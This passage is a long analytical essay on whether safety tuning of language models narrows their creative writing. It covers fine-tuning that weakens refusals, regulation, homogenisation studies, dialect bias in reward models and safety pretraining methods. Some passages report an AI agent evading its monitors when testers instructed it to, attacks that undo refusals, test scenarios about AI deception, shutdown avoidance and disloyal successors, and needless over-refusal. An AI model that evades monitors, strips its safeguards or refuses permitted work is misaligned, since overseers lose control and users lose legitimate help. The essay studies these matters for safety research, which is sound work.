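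Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether the weakened models could no longer tell a harmful request from a harmless one, or could still tell but no longer refused. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate the two kinds of request in each original model. Then they applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how well it separated the requests with

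$$d'=\frac{\text{mean score for harmful requests}-\text{mean score for harmless requests}}{\text{pooled standard deviation of the scores}}$$

and divided the result for each fine-tuned model by the result for its original. A ratio of 1 means that fine-tuning left the separation unchanged.

At the end of the user's request, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, it was typically 0.38 in models with weakened refusals and 0.87 in the others. In the models with weakened refusals, the gap between the average scores had by then shrunk to about 0.53 of its original size, and the spread had grown by a factor of 1.30. Together, these changes imply a ratio of 0.41 (0.53 divided by 1.30), close to the measured 0.38.

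The model therefore keeps the information it needs to recognise a harmful request, but the connection between that information and refusing weakens. Safety tuning can be shallow in this sense, which also helps explain why the damage is easy to repair. Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to zero with ten safety examples after the small fine-tuning run, and with fifty after the large one. They tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the repair may be harder in larger ones.

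How much this objection matters depends on who controls the model. People who chat with ChatGPT can't retrain it, and a company that adapts a model for a customer can test the result and add safety examples before releasing it. But a developer that publishes its model's weights has no such control. Everyone who downloads the model gets the creative loss, but the safety lasts only until someone fine-tunes it. The second premise is therefore strong for hosted services but much weaker for downloadable models.

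Shallow safety is a reason to build safety in earlier, not to release base models as they are, because base models have even less safety to lose. *Safety Pretraining* describes the near-zero scores after ordinary safety tuning as "a false sense of safety".

### Whether anything else is ready

The third premise is about what developers can use now. Safety pretraining is promising, but the base model in that paper still had an attack success rate of 11% without further tuning. Other safeguards work from outside the model, and leading companies use them in addition to tuning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of protection against cyberattacks: refusals learned in post-training, classifiers, and later checks for abuse. Astra also has monitors that stop it if it appears to be acting without authorisation, but OpenAI writes that these "cannot replace good alignment of our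 models as capabilities increase".

One reason to accept the creative cost is that monitors can miss things. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. The company calls alignment its "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour. The evasion is a reason not to rely on monitoring for AI agents that write code and operate computers, but it has little bearing on a program that only writes fiction.

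There is also evidence that a change outside the model can fix a serious weakness. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave worse answers than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without retraining the models, the company largely fixed this problem and some weaknesses in child safety by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation.

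A defender of tuning can reply that the new instructions worked because post-training had already taught the models to follow instructions, which a base model may fail to do. This is a good reason to keep instruction tuning, but a weaker reason to keep all the safety tuning, since the new instructions achieved some of the same effects.

Safeguards outside the model can also limit creative work, since a filter can block a dark story just as a model's refusal can. OpenAI warned users that Astra's checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

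No large developer appears to have published a trial in which the general public used a base model with such safeguards. The third premise is probably true at the end of 2026, but partly because companies have focused on tuning. The alternatives are also no longer entirely separate from tuning. OpenAI attributes some of Astra's improved alignment to changes in the model's pretraining data.

### What the law requires

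The main American rules for advanced AI don't require safety tuning, so developers can choose whether to do it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

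New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act covers developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

Neither law specifies how a developer must make its model safe. A company could offer a base model with filters around it, as long as it published a plan that dealt with the risks and followed it. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Bad advice to one suicidal user would fall outside that definition, so SB 53 does not require companies to plan for much of the harm in the first premise.

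The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has broader powers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The agency can act against deceptive practices, such as falsely claiming that a model is safe, and against unfair ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Offering an untuned model with no safeguards might count as unfair, but so might offering a tuned model that kept giving dangerous advice.

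The inquiry could still affect how companies build models, and Anthropic has said the inquiry might require changes to their design. For now, developers have legal reasons to make their products safe and describe them honestly, but no specific duty to make them safe by tuning.

### Weighing duller writing against harm

The fourth premise compares a small loss to many people with a severe loss to a few. Let q be the share of users who are at serious risk in a given week, Δp the amount by which safety tuning lowers each one's chance of serious harm, H the badness of that harm, and L the average creative loss per user. Accepting the cost makes sense if

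$$q\,\Delta p\,H>L$$

OpenAI's estimate for possible suicidal planning gives a q of 0.0015. Suppose, to invent a figure, that safety tuning lowers the chance of serious harm to each of these people by one in a thousand. It would then prevent one such harm a week for every 670,000 users. If the harm is a death, most people would probably accept 670,000 somewhat duller weeks of writing to prevent it. If the reduction were only one in a million, preventing one death would take 670 million duller weeks, and the choice would be less obvious.

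L should include only the loss that safety tuning causes. If that loss is small, the argument succeeds easily, but it justifies very little.

The case for caution is stronger because nobody can reverse a death, while a user who gets a dull story can ask for another. Some critics reply that a general narrowing of culture would also be hard to undo, so it isn't a trivial harm.

It is less clear how much of the lost variety users can recover. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that telling a model to write something as different as possible from its earlier stories helped little. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a prompt that asks for several answers together with their probabilities. A writer with a suitable computer can also run an open base model. That reduces the creative loss, but determined people who mean harm can do the same, even if base models are kept out of popular products.

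Many readers prefer the tuned text, as the crowdworkers did in West and Potts's poetry contests. If users prefer an assistant's agreeable poem, it seems odd to count all of its agreeableness as a loss to them. But a preference between two poems doesn't show whether people would mind getting much the same poem every time. Average preferences also hide the minority who want strange or disturbing work, and most of the loss falls on them.

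OpenAI has considered treating some of those users differently. In the post that described ChatGPT as restrictive, Altman said that the company now had better tools for mental health risks and could relax most of the limits. Axios reported that he promised erotica for verified adults from around December 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI reportedly shelved the "adult mode" indefinitely. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment first, and faced scrutiny from investors and from within the company. Age checks could in principle confine the restriction to children, but they don't protect an adult who becomes dependent on a chatbot.

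Developers have also found ways to make models safer without making them more restrictive. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 rarely gives harmful answers to single harmful requests and that its over-refusal rate is among the lowest of any recent model. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes giving the model short notes about earlier warning signs and training it to use them. Safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes.

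None of these reports measures the variety of a model's fiction or how readily it writes about cruelty, but they show that how often a model refuses needlessly depends on how its developer trains it. A company can therefore use the four premises to defend safety tuning for a public chatbot, but not every restriction its current method produces.

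## The argument that lost creative range is itself a harm

Weighing a death against several hundred thousand duller weeks of writing treats the creative loss as a private inconvenience. Critics of post-training think this leaves out most of what matters. A culture can lose variety even if every writer benefits. The loss may also fall mainly on people whose dialect or outlook is uncommon in the training data. And a rule against dark subjects takes a decision away from adults, even if the permitted prose is good. These complaints about culture, fairness and freedom rest on different evidence, and a developer could answer one without answering the others.

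### A library of slightly better books

Suppose a library has ten books and ten readers. Each book suits a different reader, who rates it 9 out of 10, while the other nine rate it 5, so its average rating is 5.4. A publisher then replaces all ten with copies of one polished book that everyone rates 6. The average rating rises, but a reader who knew which old book suited her now has a book she rates 6 instead of 9, and she will find nothing new on a second visit. A reader who chose at random is better off. The harm therefore depends on whether people could find the work that suited them.

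Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found a mild version of this pattern. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence adventure stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea or for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five by 8.1%. Writers who scored lowest on a word-association test of creativity gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

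The stories written with access to AI ideas were also more alike. The increase was modest, about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories, though the writers couldn't paste any AI text into their work. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer has a reason to use the AI but together they produce a narrower range of stories. They tested GPT-4, which is a tuned model, and no base model, so the experiment shows how an assistant affects a group of writers but doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

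For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays: 100 alone, 100 with suggestions from the base GPT-3, and 100 with suggestions from a later InstructGPT model. Each model supplied about a third of the text in its set of essays. The average overlap between the main points of essays on the same topic was 0.154 for unaided writers, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the unaided ones. The sentences that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the added similarity came from the model's text. This is the best evidence from human writers that tuning reduces variety, but the effect is small, and some of it may be due to the newer base model on which OpenAI built that InstructGPT model. The experiment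 also can't separate the effect of safety training from that of other tuning.

Most later work also finds that using AI narrows the range of what a group produces. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled six experiments and found that people working with AI produced ideas that were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse, or 0.66 without one outlying study. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports a finding by Moon, Green and Kushlev that a human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. But in a post for the Technical University of Munich's AI ethics institute, Barbini cites a 2025 study by Mei and colleagues in which AI contributed to collective creativity without reducing intellectual diversity. AI may also affect style more than substance. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts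 that found more uniform writing but much the same core content.

### When the models also agree with each other

People could restore some variety by using different assistants, unless the assistants write alike. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, and had 25 models answer 100 of them 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, though both came from Alibaba's Qwen family.

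Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures mean little without a fair comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher. They therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and between 20 and 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, so there is still some convergence, but less than first appeared. Jiang and colleagues now describe the unrelated answers as a reference for scale, not a matched baseline.

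Neither team has a human baseline. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 15 newer models, 80.5% of metaphors about time involved a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how many people in a sample of similar size would do so today. Some base models also favour the river when prompted like an assistant, so safety training can't be the whole cause.

### How the loss grows with the number of users

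Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, show why the share of people using an assistant matters so much. They define variety as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share x of authors uses the assistant, both works come from unaided authors with probability (1−x)², both from assisted authors with probability x², and one from each with probability 2x(1−x). Variety is therefore

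$$D(x)=(1-x)^2D_H+x^2D_A+2x(1-x)D_{HA}$$

where D_H is the average difference between two unaided works, D_A between two assisted works, and D_HA between an unaided work and an assisted one.

With invented values of 0.5 for D_H and D_HA and 0.3 for D_A, the loss of variety is 0.2x², where x is the share of authors who use the assistant. If 10% of authors use it, the loss is 0.002, which nobody would notice. If everyone does, the loss is 0.2. The last 10% of authors to adopt it cause 19 times as much loss as the first 10%. If assisted work is quite unlike unaided work, with D_HA at 0.6, a few users add variety, which peaks when a quarter of authors use the assistant. A small trial can therefore suggest that an assistant is harmless to a culture, or even good for it, and be a poor guide to what happens when nearly everyone has one.

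In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, people wrote very short stories or proposed explanations for odd events, such as stars vanishing one by one. As the share of people using AI rose, quality generally rose and variety fell, most steeply when people copied the AI's answer. Variety fell less when people wrote the final version themselves, and usually when the assistant drew on five models and many personas instead of one. The researchers calculated the effects of wider use by mixing assisted and unaided answers, so they did not observe a real population as its AI use grew.

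In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) take a different view of where AI causes harm. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors alone, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI that only helped explain metaphors they had thought of themselves. The table gives the average similarity of each metaphor to the rest of its group, so lower scores mean more variety.

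| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplied ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

In Dong and Yakura's study, AI ideas made the metaphors less varied, whereas people in Nguyen and colleagues' study who took ideas from an AI and wrote the answers themselves lost little or no variety. The difference might arise because a metaphor is nearly all idea, but so is a hypothesis about vanishing stars. AI ideas also raised individual writers' ratings in Dong and Yakura's study, so writers again had a personal incentive to use them despite the loss of variety.

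### Whether people can supply the variety themselves

Writers can ignore an AI assistant's suggestions. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested how much they do so when originality is rewarded. They had 200 people write short stories and 400 write product pitches, with or without an AI assistant. Some competed for bonuses for originality, and others earned bonuses for technical quality. Among those with AI, people rewarded for originality kept using the assistant but copied less of its text. Their pitches were more varied than those of people rewarded for quality. Their stories were too, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

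Even with the reward, however, their writing was less varied than that of people writing alone, and participants with more experience of AI relied on it more and wrote more alike. People can still write differently from one another, but it takes effort, and much everyday writing is rewarded for competence instead.

Users can also ask for something unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. A user who sees only her own story can't tell that she needs to ask, but a developer can vary the instructions for her. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment, this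 time with plots from ten AI personas, and found that the stories were as varied as those of unaided writers. If the narrowing comes from giving everyone the same assistant in the same form, developers could reduce it without retraining.

Some working artists may not want a more original model. A model that wrote strange, distinctive fiction would compete more directly with novelists, perhaps after learning from their books, so the blandness of current models gives them some protection. Most of Doshi and Hauser's raters thought that creators whose work a model draws on should be paid. This is a strong argument for payment and for control over training data, but a weaker one for bland models, since cheap, competent prose can also take work from writers, and readers' interests matter too.

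### Whose language and views disappear

Losing variety may be less tolerable if some groups lose more than others. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, non-native speakers started with more variety than native speakers, but with AI ideas the two groups did not detectably differ. The direct test of whether AI had shrunk the gap was not significant, so this is only a hint of unfairness, and research on dialect gives more direct evidence.

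In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on requests and answers translated by fixed rules into African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The translation made the reward models an average of four percentage points less accurate at picking the better answer. When a request was in African American Language, all 17 preferred replies in mainstream English. A model tuned with such scores would tend to answer dialect speakers in mainstream English, which would make it less useful for writing a novel's dialogue in their dialect.

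On human-written texts, slightly more of the reward models favoured African American Language than disfavoured it, so some of the apparent prejudice may be a reaction to awkward machine translation. The bias can also make a model less safe. When a prompt asked in mainstream English for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a number. It reversed that ranking when the prompt was translated into African American Language.

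Going back to base models wouldn't solve this. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that all nine base models tested had more trouble predicting the same dialect than standard English. On average, they gave each dialect token about 57% of the probability they gave to tokens in the standard version. Reward models added a small further bias, which changed direction with the subject. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that alignment created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from different countries, but improved performance in several languages.

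Unfairness in stories can also begin in the training text. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* describes asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. The model usually made the nurse a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the opening mentioned "the nurse and his partner", it sometimes twisted the story to make the nurse female. The paper attributes such defaults mainly to dominant patterns in pretraining data and says that post-training partly works against them.

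Tuning models towards particular cultures also has risks. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) proposes reward models that reflect the preferences of different countries, since current models over-represent Western, English-speaking views, but warns that this approach could entrench prejudice in the name of representation. A developer who wants fairness still has to decide which cultural differences deserve protection.

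### Adults and dark subjects

The complaint about freedom would apply even if tuned models wrote varied and beautiful prose. *Crime and Punishment* contains an axe murder, and in *Beloved* a mother kills her child. Adults are free to read and write such books. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that compulsion can be justified only to prevent harm to others, not for a person's own good. On this view, a developer who softens a murder scene because it might upset the person who asked for it is being paternalistic.

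The charge of paternalism applies only when the developer overrides adults for their own supposed benefit. Refusing to supply a working recipe for poison protects third parties, even if the request is for a detective story. Sexual fiction about a real person can harm someone who never agreed to it. Dropping erotica to reassure investors is a commercial decision, open to other criticisms.

Refusals by AI assistants place a real burden on anyone who has come to write with their help, though the refusals aren't censorship. Companies can rightly reply that they aren't governments and that a publisher may turn down any manuscript, and a novelist still has a pen, a word processor and open models. But an author rejected by one publisher can try many others with different tastes, whereas a few assistants with similar rules serve more than a billion people.

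Mill did not apply his principle to children, but stricter rules for them require age checks, which make adults give up some privacy. He also thought that a bystander could seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time for a warning, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. A user in a suicidal crisis may be in a similar position. But a request for a poem about despair may come from a poet or from someone in danger, and a single request often doesn't show which. The bridge example supports asking, warning and directing people to help, but not refusing to write about suicide for everyone.

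### Comparing a slight loss to many with a grave harm to a few

In the simple case for caution, the expected harm prevented per user, qΔpH, has to exceed the average creative loss, L. The cultural argument adds C, the loss to the culture as a whole. With N users, accepting the cost then makes sense if

$$N\,(q\,\Delta p\,H-L)>C$$

If most people prefer the tuned prose, L may be zero or even negative, and the argument then depends on C. Under Nguyen and colleagues' formula, C could grow faster than the number of users. But C, like L, should include only the narrowing that safety tuning causes, and nobody has measured that.

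Weighing the total creative loss against the harm prevented is itself controversial. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines Jones, who is trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a football match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. If the same reasoning applies here, no number of slightly duller stories could outweigh a preventable death. Yet societies let people drive for pleasure, knowing that some will die, and few think this wrongs the victims. One difference is that Jones's suffering is certain, while the risk from driving is spread across many people.

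Nobody can name the victims of AI harms in advance, but the risk of suicide is concentrated in a small group. Most users who lose creative range to a safety restriction are therefore protecting someone else. That is often reasonable to ask of them, especially if the restriction is narrow. The creative loss is also uneven. It may be trivial for someone who wants a birthday verse but serious for an abuse survivor who wants to write about the abuse, or for a dialect speaker whose characters all end up speaking the standard language. Their complaints are stronger than the average loss would suggest, but still weaker than a complaint about a death.

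Irreversibility seems to favour caution about safety, because death is permanent while lost creative range may be recoverable from older books. The writers in Padmakumar and He's study also kept their own variety while using the model. But Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues in which people's work continued to converge after they lost access to AI. Padmakumar and He also warn that future models may learn from today's uniform text. People who expect better models to reverse the narrowing can accept a good deal of it for now, while those who expect it to reinforce itself will want to prevent it early, even though the evidence is still weak.

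The cases differ more sharply in consent. A poisoning victim did not agree to be harmed, while an adult who asks for a violent story has agreed to read it. This difference supports strict limits on dangerous instructions and loose ones on dark fiction. Users who choose a bland assistant have at least partly accepted its blandness, but people who read what those users publish have not. No individual can accept the cultural loss on everyone's behalf, so it remains a problem for public debate.

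This weighing applies only to losses that prevent harm. Nobody is safer because a model names a character Elias and puts him in a lighthouse, or because it answers a dialect speaker in mainstream English. Even someone who agrees with Scanlon about Jones has no reason to accept these losses.

### Counting sameness as a safety risk

Some researchers want to treat homogenisation as an AI safety problem. Jiang and colleagues called it a long-term safety risk in 2025. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* argues that it should be a central concern of the AI safety field, which it says neglects present social harms in favour of future catastrophes. "Each individual narrowing looks small", the paper says, but together these narrowings could gradually reduce human influence over culture and thought, and eventually degrade knowledge and innovation. The paper also proposes that the people affected specify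 which differences matter to them, so that researchers can measure how far a model's output concentrates on its defaults.

The measurement proposal is easier to defend than the forecast. Experiments support the claim that AI can make a group's writing more alike, but not the further steps in the argument that lead to a lasting loss of human control. The paper also draws a parallel with social media, where recommendation algorithms have contributed to polarisation and, in some cases, violence. But polarisation drives groups apart, and an assistant that gives everyone the same answer would seem to have a different effect.

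Dhingra makes the more limited point that training for one goal can damage another. A model can become safer while its fiction and its portrayal of social groups grow narrower. A developer who doesn't accept any forecast of cultural collapse could still act on this by reporting how varied a model's stories are and how it treats different dialects, alongside its attack success rate.

Such a report would need human writing for comparison, which is becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to gather human answers to three prompts from crowdworkers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers and did not use them as a baseline.

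## How safety can be built into a base model

Later fine-tuning can weaken the safety a model learned in post-training, so several research groups have tried to make the base model itself safer by changing the text it learns from. If that worked well enough, a developer could do less safety tuning afterwards, which would reduce any creative loss the tuning causes.

A model can do harm only if it is both able and inclined to produce something dangerous. One model may contain the steps for growing a dangerous virus but decline to give them, while another may be willing to help but get the steps wrong. Some harms need no special knowledge. A model can insult people in ordinary words, so a developer can't remove that ability without removing much of the language. Most safety pretraining aims to change what a model is inclined to write, while filters for dangerous science are meant to remove the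 ability to produce it.

### Labelling good and bad text

One method, called conditional training, keeps harmful text in the training data but labels it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested it on models with 124 million parameters. A program scored the toxicity of each sentence in the training text. The researchers put a marker meaning "good" before the less toxic sentences and one meaning "bad" before the rest. They then trained the model in the usual way to predict both the markers and the text. To get acceptable text, they gave the model the "good" marker and let it continue.

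By Bayes' rule, the ideal probability of a sentence x after the "good" marker is

$$p(x\mid\text{good})=\frac{p(\text{good}\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

Suppose an ordinary model would write harmless sentence A 50% of the time, harmless sentence B 30% of the time and an abusive sentence 20% of the time. If the labels are always right, p(good | x) is 1 for A and B and 0 for the abusive sentence, and p(good) is 0.8. Asking for good text then gives A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%, which keeps their ratio at five to three. Perfect labels would therefore not narrow the harmless text, and neither would a reward that measured only harm. In the experiment, however, the variety of words fell somewhat.

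The average toxicity score of the model's output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with labels. Korbak and colleagues also tried ordinary pretraining on half or nine-tenths of the data, followed by fine-tuning that used the toxicity scores. Neither version scored as low as the model trained with labels from the start. They ran similar experiments on leaks of personal information and on badly formatted computer code. When another language model wrote prompts to extract personal information, the model trained with labels throughout leaked as much after ten rounds of attack as the fine-tuned one did after one.

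Korbak and colleagues compared labelling with discarding the worst documents. Discarding them also prevented a lot of unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method they tried. Labelling lets a model learn from a bad document without learning to imitate it by default.

These were very small models, and nobody turned them into assistants. The same program labelled the training text and judged the output, so the models may have learned to avoid only what that program could detect. The attacks were still becoming more effective after ten rounds.

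### One harmful page, rewritten

*Safety Pretraining* describes a longer procedure, used to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The researchers first score web pages from 0, for pages suitable for anyone, to 5, for material such as violent threats or instructions for illegal acts. A language model and a smaller classifier both score each page, and the researchers use the higher score. This catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. One model the researchers tested as a scorer gave a 4 to a page about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

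One page in the data is about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging, and such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rest of the page is website clutter about comments and user accounts. The procedure rewrites pages that score from 1 to 3, so this page presumably fell in that range.

Another language model rewrites the text in a format picked at random, such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a children's video. It is told to keep all the main ideas, explain why they are sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. It turned the Duluth page into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of American history, often connected to racism.

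The printed excerpt of this conversation leaves out Duluth, the year and the souvenir trade, although the researchers say that rewriting preserves essential facts. It also has the victims hanging from trees, which the original page doesn't mention. A model trained on the new version learns that lynching was wrong but learns less about what happened.

If a page scores 4 or 5, perhaps because it urges readers to attack a minority, a language model instead turns it into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses, explains why and perhaps suggests an alternative. A language model then rewrites the dialogue as a short article with a moral lesson.

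The researchers also inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe passages, making up about 5% of each passage's length, so that the model learns to associate the marker with harmful text. A text generation method called SafeBeam uses this association. At each step, it calculates how likely the marker is to come next after each of several possible continuations. It then discards the riskiest half and keeps the most probable continuations from the rest.

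To find out how much each step contributed, the researchers trained several versions of the model, gave them all instruction and safety tuning, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that score 0 | 43.8% |
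| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model less safe than training on all the pages, perhaps because it had never learned how to respond to harmful material. The best result depends on SafeBeam as well as on the changes to the data. The markers also had to be included during pretraining; adding them only at the tuning stage left the rate at about 30%.

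Average scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The evidence on over-refusal is less clear. The paper's introduction reports a modest increase, but its test with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects found none. A later study using the same methods found slightly more over-refusal with SafeBeam when the safety material was present from the start.

### When to introduce the safety material

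In that later study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe pages alone. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and other safety material at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never.

With ordinary text generation, the base models that received the material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. The model that trained only on safe pages was the least safe, which confirms the earlier result. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the 20% version did best.

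With SafeBeam, including everything from the start usually worked better. Sam and colleagues suggest that this gives the model more time to connect the warning marker with harmful text. But when they attacked the models with strings of characters that a program had optimised to break down refusals, SafeBeam worked better in the models that had started at 20% or 60%. The best time to start therefore depends on how a developer plans to generate text and which attacks it expects.

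Average scores on seven tests of ability ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model trained on safety material from the earliest point scored highest. A later start also meant less safety material in total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. But the models did not become steadily safer as the amount increased, so timing probably matters too.

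### Stories about well-behaved AI

Much writing about AI, in both safety research and science fiction, describes systems that deceive people or turn against them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models pick up this behaviour from training on such text. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their pretraining text contained about AI. For two of them, other language models wrote millions of documents, including news articles, research papers and passages of science fiction. The documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving well in one model's set and badly in the other's. Each set made up about 1% of its model's training text.

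The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice of two actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The documents covered about two-thirds of the scenarios, and the researchers held out the rest. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | Situations kept back |
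|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The middle column shows how the model did in situations for which it had already read the right answers. The last column is more convincing, because the model also did well in situations that its documents didn't cover. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, so a developer wouldn't need to delete every story about an AI that harms people.

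All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which included safety examples. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Even the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one after SFT and DPO, so simple imitation doesn't explain the effect.

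Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, or in a short extra stage at the end. Trying the method this way takes much less computing than a full training run, each of which took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points.

Choosing an answer in a quiz is very different from acting well with real power, and the researchers warn that their models are too weak for more realistic tests. The scenarios are also mostly about an AI system's own conduct, such as deception or avoiding shutdown, so they don't show whether the model would respond better to a suicidal user or refuse to help a poisoner.

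### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Filtering can do more when it targets a specific body of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep 6.9-billion-parameter models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the documents in the training data contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. A classifier could then check the rest, to avoid discarding harmless biology. The strictest version skipped this check and removed every document with at least two terms. The complete procedure needed less than 1% of the computation used for training.

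On questions about the dangerous material, the filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes guess from the wording. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best post-training safeguards. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than undoing a refusal because an attacker has to find the knowledge and teach it to the model, rather than just change the model's behaviour. The public dataset used in the attack, together with its tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

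Filtering protects much less when the user supplies the information it removed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models the abstract that contained each answer. Both the filtered and the unfiltered models could answer well. A model connected to a search engine might therefore recover much of what the filter removed. A post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text helped against this attack, but none of the defences held when an attacker both supplied the text and fine-tuned the model. A company that hosts its own model could use this weakness to give dangerous references to trusted scientists while withholding them from everyone else.

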